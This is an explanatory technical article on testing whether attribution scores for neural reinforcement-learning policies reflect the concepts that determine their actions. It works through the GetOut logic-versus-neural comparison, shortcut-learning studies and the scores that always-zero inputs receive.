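# Judging a neural policy's explanations by the concepts that determine its actions

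## Policies, concepts and attribution scores

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The agent may be a robot, a car or a program that plays a video game. For hard tasks, the function is usually a neural network, and reading its trained weights does not explain why, for example, a car braked. Researchers have therefore built methods that score each input by how much it mattered to a given action. These scores also need checking, and one proposed check is whether the concepts that determine the action score high and irrelevant concepts score low.

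Many neural policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's state as a list of features, each with a range of values. A deterministic policy returns one action for a state $s$, written $\pi(s)=a$, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the agent receives only partial information about the state, that information is called its observation.

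The features differ a good deal between systems. In simple control tasks they are named quantities such as position or velocity. The Atari agents trained in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) take in four stacked video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 unnamed numbers. A driving policy of the kind formalised in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) takes in camera images from several angles and the vehicle's own state, and outputs a trajectory of waypoints.

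A concept is a property of the situation that a person can name, such as "the agent has the key". Some policies receive concepts directly as inputs. If a policy receives pixels instead, no single input corresponds to the key, and the network has the concept only if it computes it on the way to the action. Comparing pixel scores with concepts then requires grouping the pixels, for instance by masking a whole object at once. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this grouping as part of the problem's definition, because a study can compare scores over pixels with scores over objects only if it states how one maps to the other.

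Saulières distinguishes between explanations of a whole policy, a sequence of actions, and a single action. An explainer can account for a single action by describing what the agent stood to gain from it or by identifying the features of the current state that led to it. Attribution scores belong to the second approach and consist of one number per feature, for one action in one state. Laid over an image as a heatmap, they form a saliency map.

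### How the scores come about

Here $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is its $i$-th feature, and $f(x)$ is the single number to explain. That number is usually the probability of the chosen action or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. Some methods for game-playing agents instead explain the network's estimate of future reward, so two saliency maps of the same moment may explain different outputs.

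The **plain gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, that is, how fast the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

**Gradient times input** multiplies that slope by the feature's present value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite order, even for a model simple enough to check by hand. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that forecasts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so $x_2$ ranks first. Gradient times input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, so $x_1$ ranks first. Both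 rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much an extra dollar in each investment would add to the forecast, while gradient times input measures how much each investment contributes to the current total.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

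$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The averaging deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a function of one variable rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input a score of zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the average slope of one half by the distance of 2, which gives a score of 1, the whole change in the function. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

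**Perturbation** needs no calculus. The explainer blurs, masks or replaces a feature and measures how far the output moves, with $r$ as the replacement value:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i \leftarrow r]})$$

**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the features could arrive:

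$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than about twenty features. Researchers therefore use approximations, most often the family of methods known as SHAP.

Shapley values are also complete, but completeness determines only the sum of the scores. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$, with both features starting from zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller feature, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

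### What stands in for a missing feature

All of these methods except the plain gradient compare the present input with one in which something is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the way people assign blame, by imagining the same events without the suspected cause. An input to a network can't simply be left out, because every input slot has to hold a number. Qian and colleagues point out that a trained policy is generally undefined on a partial state. The value used to represent absence is called the baseline. Common choices are zero, the average over the training data, a blurred copy of the image or a random draw from the data. Gradient times input also has a baseline, though it doesn't appear in the formula, because the method is the crudest approximation of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

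The choice of baseline changes the attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of zero and $x_2$ a score of one, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Zero is an especially awkward stand-in for a missing value because it can be a real one. A black pixel is part of the picture, and a velocity of zero means that the cart is standing still.

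Replacing features can also produce an off-distribution input, one unlike any in the network's training data. For example, $(1,0)$ is off-distribution if the two features always had equal values in training. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output may then drop simply because the network wasn't trained on similar inputs, which reveals little about the feature. To avoid this, Qian and colleagues fill in the absent features with values that occur alongside the present ones in the states their policy visits. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it has a drawback that will become clear once "determines the action" is defined.

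### Necessary concepts and sufficient sets

A concept is necessary for an action if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the action. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, call this a but-for cause. A set of concepts is sufficient if their present values fix the action whatever values the others take, within a stated range of inputs. With $A(x)$ for the action the policy puts out at $x$, and $U$ for the range:

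$$\text{necessary: } A(x_{[x_i\leftarrow a']}) \neq A(x) \text{ for some } a' \neq x_i$$

$$\text{sufficient: } A(z) = A(x) \text{ for every } z \in U \text{ with } z_S = x_S$$

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the definitions with three yes-or-no features and an output that is "yes" when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. In a game, the action could be "head for the door", and the features could be "the agent has the key", "the door is in view" and "no enemy is near". When all three hold, the sum is 0.6. Without the key, it falls to 0.2 and the action changes, so the key is necessary. If only the door is out of view, or only an enemy is near, the sum is 0.5 and the agent still heads for the door, so neither of these features is necessary. The key alone gives only 0.4, so it is not sufficient, but the key together with either of the other two features is sufficient.

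A sufficient set is most informative when it contains nothing superfluous. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives two names used in the literature for such minimal sets, "prime implicants" and "abductive explanations". Clean cases are rare in large networks, so Mothilal and colleagues also define graded versions: the share of situations in which a value is a cause of the output, and the share in which fixing the value preserves the output. Their definitions assume that each feature can change independently of the rest, which is often false in a game. For example, an agent cannot hold the key while the only key lies on the floor.

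### Three meanings of "determines the action"

The phrase "the concepts that determine its actions" can refer to what the task requires, what this particular network's output depends on, or what varied together with the action in the data. The two definitions above capture the second meaning. Suppose a player needs a key to open a locked door, and in every training level a torch hung beside the key. The task requires the key whichever network is playing, but this network may depend on the torch, and in a log of past games both would be correlated with the same moves.

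*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by Camburu against confusing what the task requires with what the network depends on, since an accurate description of a model's decision process differs from a correct argument for solving the task. Confusing dependence with co-variation is easier, because "necessity" and "sufficiency" are used for both. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal versions of both terms. In the probabilistic version, the sufficiency of a concept for an action is the probability of the action given the concept, and its necessity is the probability of the concept given the action. Anyone can compute these probabilities from a log without access to the network.

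Shapley values can fall on either side of this line, depending on how the explainer fills in absent features. Suppose a network's output is simply $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. If the explainer fills in absent features independently of the present ones (the interventional version), $x_1$ receives all the credit. If it fills them in from values that occurred together (the conditional version), the two features share the credit equally, although the network does not use $x_2$. The realistic inputs that Qian and colleagues chose have this drawback. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data. The interventional version is better suited to showing what a network's output depends on, provided that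 the altered inputs stay within a range where the network's behaviour is meaningful.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches the reasons a person would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must evaluate the two separately. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual grounds. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

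Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Labels for the "right" reasons do not help either, because they reflect assumptions about what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If a policy moves its agent into a pit, a list of good reasons for moving will not include what that action depended on. Even if people perform better with an explanation, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot errors from the highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

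Plausible explanations are still appealing. Ancona and colleagues observe that people judge an attribution method more favourably when its output resembles what they expect. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument holds for an ordinary trained network. It is weaker when researchers have built in what the network relies on, because they then know part of the answer beforehand. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that no explanation is perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as yes or no. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) follows this approach, defining scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance,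 and if training prepared the model for the altered states those interventions produce. Researchers have many other measures of faithfulness, which do not always agree.

### The test and its reference set

The test under examination has two halves:

1. Concepts that are necessary for the action receive high scores.
2. Concepts that are irrelevant to it receive low scores.

The test must require both that relevant concepts score high and that irrelevant ones score low, because a method could meet either requirement alone by scoring everything high or everything low. Sundararajan and colleagues state two similar axioms. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. If the function does not depend mathematically on a feature, that feature's score must be zero. The second axiom is narrower than the test's requirement for irrelevant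 concepts, because a network can have weights on an input that was zero in every state it received.

Some concepts are neither necessary nor irrelevant, and the test does not cover them. In the door example, "the door is in view" is not necessary, but removing it along with "no enemy is near" stops the agent from heading for the door. Replacing one feature at a time with zero gives scores of 1 for the key and 0 for each of the other two concepts, while Shapley values with an all-zero baseline are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both methods rank the key first, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Another problem is that necessity depends on whether the action changes, while most scores measure how far a probability moves. A concept can shift a probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the action.

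A larger problem than these is where to get the reference set, the list of determining concepts. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows a deep network's true reason, because that reason is unknown. Researchers have therefore taken the reference set from other sources, including the written rules of a game, cues they planted, experts' labels, edited game states, logical searches for minimal sufficient sets, and interventions on concepts inside the network. Interventions give evidence about what the network depends on, whereas rules and expert labels describe what the task requires. If the task requires the key but the network depends on the torch, a perfectly faithful explanation will fail a test based on the task's requirements, and one that highlights the key will pass.

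## The GetOut game: a neural policy compared with written rules

A game with simple rules is an obvious place to look for a reference set. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with one called GetOut, adapted from Procgen, a collection of video games for testing agents. The agent must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy. It can go left, go right, jump or stand still. Delfosse and colleagues trained a neural network and a policy made of logical rules to play it, computed attribution scores for both in a single state, and concluded that the rule-based policy gave the better explanation of its move. The comparison takes up only one paragraph of their paper, but it uses both halves of the test, and a little calculus is enough to check most of the inference.

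### The two agents

Both agents receive descriptions of the game's objects instead of pixels, but the descriptions differ. The neural agent's inputs include the positions and velocities of objects along each axis. The logic policy, NUDGE, receives statements called atoms, such as "the key is to the right of the agent", each with a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. According to the guide to the published code, also titled *NUDGE*, a short Python function for each relation computes that value from the game state.

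NUDGE then applies weighted rules to the atoms. In GetOut, the agent jumps if the enemy is close (weight 0.57). It goes right if it lacks the key and the key is on its right (0.29), or if it has the key and the door is on its right (0.56). Two matching rules cover going left. The same rules scored 17.9 on average with the learned weights and 11.6 with every weight fixed at 1.

People supplied the vocabulary for these rules ("close by", "on the right", "has the key"), and a search assembled the rules from it. The search starts with a bare rule for each action, adds one atom at a time, and keeps the candidates whose action probabilities best match those of a trained neural policy. Further training adjusts the rules' weights to raise the reward. Because the search compares only actions, the rules may not capture the concepts that determine the neural policy's actions. In the earlier example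 of the key and the torch, a rule about the key would match the moves of a network that depended on the torch.

### Why the logic policy's scores match its rule

Delfosse and colleagues chose a state in which the agent has no key, the key is on its right, and NUDGE moves it right. They computed the gradient of the action with respect to each atom. The gradients were large for the atoms "does not have the key" and "the key is on the right". They turned these two atoms into the explanation that the agent goes right because it lacks the key and the key is on its right.

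The way NUDGE evaluates a rule makes this result almost inevitable. It multiplies the values $v_1,\dots,v_L$ of the atoms in the rule's conditions, so the slope for one atom is the product of the others:

$$b = \prod_{l=1}^{L} v_l, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial v_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} v_j$$

If "the key is on the right" has the value 0.9 and the rule's other atoms have the value 1, the slope is 1 for that atom and 0.9 for each of the others. An atom that does not appear in the rule has a slope of zero through that rule. The gradients therefore show which atoms the rule contains, which anyone could already see by reading it. This is a useful check on the calculation, but the result is expected.

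The same formula can give the largest slope to a condition that fails. Suppose the door is also on the agent's right. In the rule for walking to the door, "has the key" is the only false atom, so its slope is about 1, while the slopes of the true atoms are about 0. A reader who looked only at the sizes of these slopes might conclude that the agent went right because it had the key. Delfosse and colleagues avoid this by computing separate gradients for "right, to the key" and "right, to the door". An ordinary neural policy has a single output for going right, so its gradients cannot be separated by purpose.

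### The neural agent's scores

For the neural agent in the same state, again using gradients with respect to the inputs, Delfosse and colleagues report the four highest scores:

- the key's x-position, 1.22
- the key's x-velocity, 1.21
- the enemy's y-velocity, 1.10
- the door's x-position, 0.77

They make two objections. The agent's own x-position should be among the highest scores and is not, and the key's velocity is irrelevant to the decision. Set out in full, their inference runs as follows:

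1. Going right to fetch the key makes sense only if the key is to the right of the agent.
2. Whether it is depends on two numbers, the key's x-position and the agent's.
3. A consistent explanation should therefore give both numbers high scores and the key's velocity a low one.
4. The neural agent's scores do neither.
5. NUDGE therefore produces better explanations than the neural agent.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the task correctly. Step 3 assumes that the network solves the task by comparing the two positions, but an explanation is supposed to show how the network solves it.

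The check also covers only part of the rule. One of the rule's two conditions is "does not have the key", but the neural agent's top four inputs don't include one for holding the key, and Delfosse and colleagues do not mention this. The network might receive whether the agent has the key as a separate input, or it might infer this from the key's position if the game moves or removes the key after the agent picks it up. Neither the paper's appendix, which gives learning rates and complete rule sets, nor the guide to the code lists the neural agent's inputs.

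### What the missing score shows

Suppose that the network's output for going right depends only on the distance from the agent to the key, $f = g(x_{\text{key}} - x_{\text{agent}})$, with both positions on the same scale. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{key}}} = g'(x_{\text{key}} - x_{\text{agent}}), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{agent}}} = -\,g'(x_{\text{key}} - x_{\text{agent}})$$

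If the network uses only the gap between the agent and the key, the two gradients are equal and opposite. With the agent at 3 and the key at 8, moving the key to 9 has the same effect as moving the agent back to 2, since either move widens the gap from 5 to 6. A key score of 1.22 would therefore imply an agent score of −1.22. A flat stretch in the function could not explain the difference, because it would shrink both gradients by the same factor. If the agent's score really was small, the network was not simply comparing these two positions, and the missing score is not necessarily a defect in the explanation.

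The strength of this evidence depends on details that the paper leaves out. Most importantly, Delfosse and colleagues do not state whether they ranked the scores by absolute value or by signed value, and all four published scores are positive. In a signed ranking, an agent score of −1.22 would be near the bottom of the list. The agent's position would then be missing from the top four because the network was comparing it with the key's.

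The scores also depend on how the inputs are scaled. If the scores were ranked by size, the agent's score was at most 0.77, so the key's was at least 1.6 times as large. A network that compared the two positions perfectly would produce a ratio of 1.6 if one unit of the key's input represented 1.6 times as much distance as one unit of the agent's.

The other objects complicate matters further. A network might compare the agent's position with those of the key, the door and the enemy. Sliding the whole scene sideways would then change nothing, so the gradients for all the x-positions would have to add up to zero:

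$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{agent}}} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{key}}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{door}}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{enemy}}}\right)$$

A network that uses the agent's position in every comparison it makes can have gradients of 1.22 for the key, −0.77 for the door, −0.45 for the enemy and exactly zero for the agent. These gradients fit the published scores if the scores are absolute values. A small score for the agent is therefore evidence against a network that compares only the agent and the key, but not against every network that works with relative positions.

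The objection about the key's velocity is harder to assess, because neither the paper nor the guide to the code states whether the key ever moves. If the key lies still, its velocity is always zero, so training never corrects the weights attached to that input, and the network can have a steep slope on it. The enemy's vertical velocity is less clearly irrelevant than the key's horizontal velocity, because anything that makes jumping more likely makes going right less likely.

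### A bad explanation or a bad reason

The neural agent's scores can be interpreted in two ways. The network may compare the agent's position with the key's, in which case the scores are a bad explanation because they don't reflect that comparison. Or the scores may accurately explain a network that chooses actions for bad reasons. For instance, the network might go right whenever the key is beyond a certain point on the screen, regardless of where the agent is, which would work well enough if the agent usually started on the left.

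The comparison with NUDGE cannot be used to decide between them, because the rule produces NUDGE's actions but only describes what the task requires of the neural agent. A faithful explanation of the neural agent's actions could therefore differ from the rule.

The difference in inputs also favours NUDGE. The agent's x-position cannot be missing from NUDGE's explanation, because a Python function has already combined it with the key's x-position in the atom "the key is on the right". A fairer comparison would carry NUDGE's gradients back through that function to the positions, and the scores might then look much less convincing. For example, if the function were a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of the distance between agent and key, then at a distance of 5 units the atom's value would be 0.993 and the curve's slope only 0.007. The positions would therefore score almost nothing, even though the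 atom would still score close to 1.

Deciding between the verdicts would require changing the game state and watching what the neural agent does. The table shows how two simple networks should respond, assuming that the agent still lacks the key and the enemy is far away.

| Change to the state | Network that ignores the agent's position | Network that compares agent and key |
|---|---|---|
| Move the agent to the far side of the key | Still goes right | Goes left |
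| Move the key to the far side of the agent | Depends on where the key lands | Goes left |
| Slide all the objects sideways together | May change its action | Keeps its action |

If the agent's score was small and the network behaved as in the middle column, the score would be faithful and the network's reason would be bad. If the network behaved as in the right-hand column, the small score would be misleading about the choice of action, although the gradient would still be correct as a slope, since it describes only the effect of tiny changes. The verdicts could also differ between inputs. For example, the network might neglect the agent's position while the key's velocity never affected a move.

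One state and one trained network are too few for the test, which would need many states, several networks trained from different random starting points, and at least one other attribution method. Delfosse and colleagues show explanations for two more GetOut states, but only for NUDGE.

The scores provide some indirect evidence about the neural agent's reasons. In GetOut+, a larger world with five enemies, the neural agent averaged −20.9 without retraining, barely better than random play at −22.5, while NUDGE averaged 3.6. A network that relied on fixed screen positions would fail in a larger world, but a network that compared positions correctly might also fail if it had never encountered more than one enemy.

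### Networks that are right for the wrong reasons

Delfosse and colleagues support their reading by citing earlier work from the same university as showing that neural networks trained on logical concepts often produce wrong explanations unless they receive extra supervision. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) studied image classifiers, not policies. They generated scenes of coloured shapes and sorted them into classes by rule. Scenes in one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was grey in all of that class's training and validation images, but its colour was random in the test images. A model that had learned "grey cube" would do well in validation and badly in the test.

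Stammer and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which works directly on the pixels, with a neuro-symbolic model, which first converts the image into a list of objects and their attributes and then classifies the list with a second network. They also retrained both models with feedback on their explanations. The feedback penalised the convolutional network when its heatmaps strayed from the relevant objects, and the neuro-symbolic model when its attribution scores strayed from the class rules. These are the accuracies on the three-class version of the task, in per cent:

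| Model | Validation (cube always grey) | Test (cube any colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Convolutional network with feedback | 99.7 | 70.8 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Neuro-symbolic model with feedback | 100.0 | 91.3 |

The drop from validation to test is evidence of misplaced reliance that does not depend on any explanation, so it can be used to interpret the neuro-symbolic model's scores. Stammer and colleagues computed these scores with integrated gradients, and they highlighted the planted attributes. A global correction that the model should never use grey raised test accuracy on the cube-and-cylinder class from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent. Although the explanations did not match the class rule, they were largely right about what the model relied on, which is why correcting the model through them worked.

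For GetOut, this result suggests that the neural agent's explanation was good but its reasons were bad. It does not support the claim that NUDGE's explanations are better. Stammer and colleagues also measured how far the model's scores were from the class rules, and feedback cut that error by 73 per cent. They used integrated gradients for attribution both before and after the feedback, so the improvement came from a change in the model.

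The opposite mistake is to trust a network because its heatmaps highlight the right objects. After feedback, the convolutional network's heatmaps clearly highlighted the relevant objects, yet its test accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. A heatmap over the large cube looks the same whether the network uses the cube's size or its colour, so the retrained network would pass a check of which objects scored high while still relying on the wrong property.

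Stammer and colleagues planted a misleading cue, and GetOut has no known equivalent. Even in their experiment, the convolutional network did not rely on every cue. A second class also had one, a small sphere that was always metal in training, but it caused the network no apparent difficulty. Their results show that a network can reach correct answers for wrong reasons, but not how often that happens without a planted cue.

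### How later systems checked their explanations

Later neuro-symbolic work has mostly tested the policies and only illustrated the explanations. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combines a logic policy like NUDGE with a neural policy that works on pixels. It explains the logic part with gradients on atoms and the neural part with integrated gradients. The paper sets out to demonstrate "faithful explanations", but it supports them only with example heatmaps and rules. Its quantitative tests measure how well the agents play. In three Atari games with enemies or barrels removed, a purely neural agent scored 0 in each, while BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263. These scores are good evidence that BlendRL copes with changed games, where neural agents often fail because they rely on shortcuts, such as following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball in Pong. The scores don't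 show whether a bright patch on one of BlendRL's heatmaps marks something that the action depended on.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, replaced logical rules with short equations over object coordinates. To explain a decision, they give GPT-4 the coordinates, the action and the gradient for each coordinate, and ask it for a plain-language explanation. Their system masks the coordinates of objects that are not on the screen, because otherwise the policy could exploit meaningless numbers and its equations would no longer be interpretable. This precaution is directly relevant to GetOut. In preliminary experiments, they also found that strict instructions to GPT-4 brought its explanations closer to the policy's actual actions. The explanations still can't be more faithful than the gradients they are based on,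 and fluent prose makes a misleading gradient harder to notice.

Written rules also have a weakness as a reference set, because a word in a rule may not mean what a reader expects. In NUDGE, people define "on the right" by hand. *GRAIL* (2026) extends BlendRL by letting the agent learn such relations from play. In the game Kangaroo, the learned version of "left of the ladder" requires the agent to be both left of the ladder and at the correct height. An explanation that cites "left of the ladder" would name the correct atom but mislead anyone who took the words literally.

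In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) used readable rules to choose among skills that a neural network can learn, and left the movements to the networks. They checked whether the agents pursued the goals in the game's manual, exploited flaws in the reward, and coped with simplified versions of the game. Such checks can expose bad reasons at the level of goals, but neural networks still produce the individual movements, so the problem in the GetOut comparison remains for those movements.

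*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that existing frameworks for evaluating explanations are designed mainly for feature attribution in static supervised learning, where each input has one correct label and no decision affects the next. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) comes closer to the kind of test that GetOut lacked. It studies a team of agents that fight enemy units and whose network learned its own concepts. In one analysis, the activation of a concept linked to a particular enemy falls as that enemy moves away and drops sharply when it dies, which establishes that the activation and the enemy's state vary together. Another analysis forces a concept to 0 or to 1 during play. The unmodified team won all of its games. With one concept held at 0 it won none of ten, and with the same concept held at 1 it won three. Holding a concept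 constant for a whole game may give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could account for part of the drop in wins at both settings. A win rate also depends on hundreds of decisions, so even a large drop does not identify which actions the concept determined.

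## Inputs that are always zero

The key's velocity had one of the highest scores in the GetOut comparison, although the key may never have moved. Because of the way networks learn, an attribution method can give an always-zero feature a high score without any error in the calculation.

### Why training leaves the weight alone

The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. For unit $j$ of that layer:

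$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

Training measures the network's error with a loss $L$ and moves each weight a small step down the slope of that loss. By the chain rule, the slope for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\,x_i, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the error signal that reaches the unit. In reinforcement learning it comes from rewards instead of labelled answers, but the factor $x_i$ is the same. If $x_i$ is zero in every training state, the slope is zero at every step, and the weight keeps its random starting value $w_{ji}^{(0)}$. The plain gradient then depends on that value:

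$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}^{(0)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}$$

Training changes the factors $\partial f/\partial z_j$, because they depend on the later layers and on the other inputs. The score of an always-zero feature can therefore grow during training, even though the network has learned nothing about that feature.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does shrink the leftover weight. An appendix to *The staircase property* (2021) proves this for networks that learn one neuron at a time. The loss has zero slope for a weight on a blank input, so only the penalty on large weights affects it, and the weight shrinks to zero. In practice, the fraction left after $T$ steps is about $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a million steps, a decay strength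 of 0.01 leaves about 5 per cent of the starting weight, while 0.0001 leaves about 97 per cent.

Normalising the inputs does not help. It subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation. An always-zero feature is still zero afterwards, so its weight still gets no updates. Its standard deviation is also zero, so the training program has to add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the divisor is then 0.0001, the slope with respect to the raw input is 10,000 times as steep as that with respect to the normalised input.

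If an input $x_i$ always equals a nonzero constant $c$, training does update its weight $w_{ji}$, but the output depends on the weight and the bias only through the sum $w_{ji}\,c + b_j$. The data cannot determine how that sum is split between the two, so part of the weight's random starting value remains after training.

### A worked example

Consider a policy with three inputs. The key's offset $k$ is positive when the key is to the right of the agent, $h$ is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not, and $v$ is the key's velocity, which is always zero. The agent goes right if the following score, or logit, is positive:

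$$\text{logit} = 0.8k - 1.5h + 0.9v$$

In the state $k=1$, $h=0$, $v=0$, the logit is 0.8 and the agent goes right. Moving the key to $k=-1$ would make the logit −0.8, and giving the agent the key would make it −0.7. Either change flips the action, so $k$ and $h$ are both necessary. The velocity is irrelevant if the range includes only states that occur. If the range also included $v=-1$, the logit would be −0.1 and the velocity would count as necessary too. Each reference set therefore needs a specified range of states.

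The absolute gradients are 0.8 for $k$, 1.5 for $h$ and 0.9 for $v$. The plain gradient fails the test because it ranks the velocity above the key's offset.

Gradient times input gives 0.8, 0 and 0. This removes the velocity, but it also removes "has the key", even though picking up the key would flip the action. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and replacing one input at a time with zero would give the same scores here, because Ancona and colleagues prove that all three methods agree for a linear model.

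Shapley values do better if the baseline comes from the data. Suppose that the key's offset averages 0 and that the agent holds the key in half of all states, so that the averages are $k=0$, $h=0.5$ and $v=0$. For a linear policy, each Shapley value is the weight times the input's distance from its average:

$$\phi_k = 0.8(1-0) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_h = -1.5(0-0.5) = 0.75, \qquad \phi_v = 0.9(0-0) = 0$$

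Both necessary concepts now score high and the irrelevant one scores zero. The score for $h$ still depends on how often the agent holds the key. If the agent held it in only a tenth of states, $h$ would score 0.15, even though picking up the key would still flip the action. With a baseline of $h=1$, $h$ would score 1.5.

In this state, $h$ and $v$ are both zero, but across the data $h$ is sometimes 1 while $v$ is always 0. The feature $h$ is an informative zero, meaning that it affects the action by being zero.

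### Black boxes and shifted pixels

Informative zeros are common in images, where zero often stands for black. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) placed black squares on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs, chosen at random so that only the squares distinguished the two groups. They trained a classifier to detect the squares, and it was right on 99.8 per cent of test images. Yet a saliency method called Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero, because its last step multiplies the result by the pixel values. When Brocki and Chung left out the multiplication, the saliency map highlighted the square.

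They also found the problem in ordinary pictures. Dark sunglasses scored low as evidence for "eyeglasses", while the skin around them scored high. Rescaling the pixels only changed which colour the method underrated. Many image classifiers use values from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes middle grey zero, and the method then gave low scores to the grey feathers of an owl.

The same thing happens in the worked example if a programmer replaces "has the key" with "lacks the key", $n = 1-h$. The logit becomes $0.8k + 1.5n - 1.5 + 0.9v$, and the policy is unchanged. In the same state, $n$ is 1, so gradient times input gives this concept a score of 1.5 instead of 0.

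Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested this kind of re-encoding on a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks made identical predictions, with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Their plain gradients were also identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different heatmaps for the two networks. A completely black image worked as a baseline for integrated gradients because it shifted with the data. This baseline failed when they added a chequered pattern instead of a uniform shift, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap.

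An always-zero feature scores zero under gradient times input, but adding a constant to it can make its score nonzero. If a programmer recorded the key's velocity as $v+1$, the input would always be 1. With the bias adjusted to compensate, the policy would act exactly as before, but the velocity would score 0.9.

The table compares what common methods give the two kinds of zero in the worked example, as absolute scores.

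| Method | Always-zero feature $v$ | Informative zero $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the state | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Change in the logit when noise moves one input by 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
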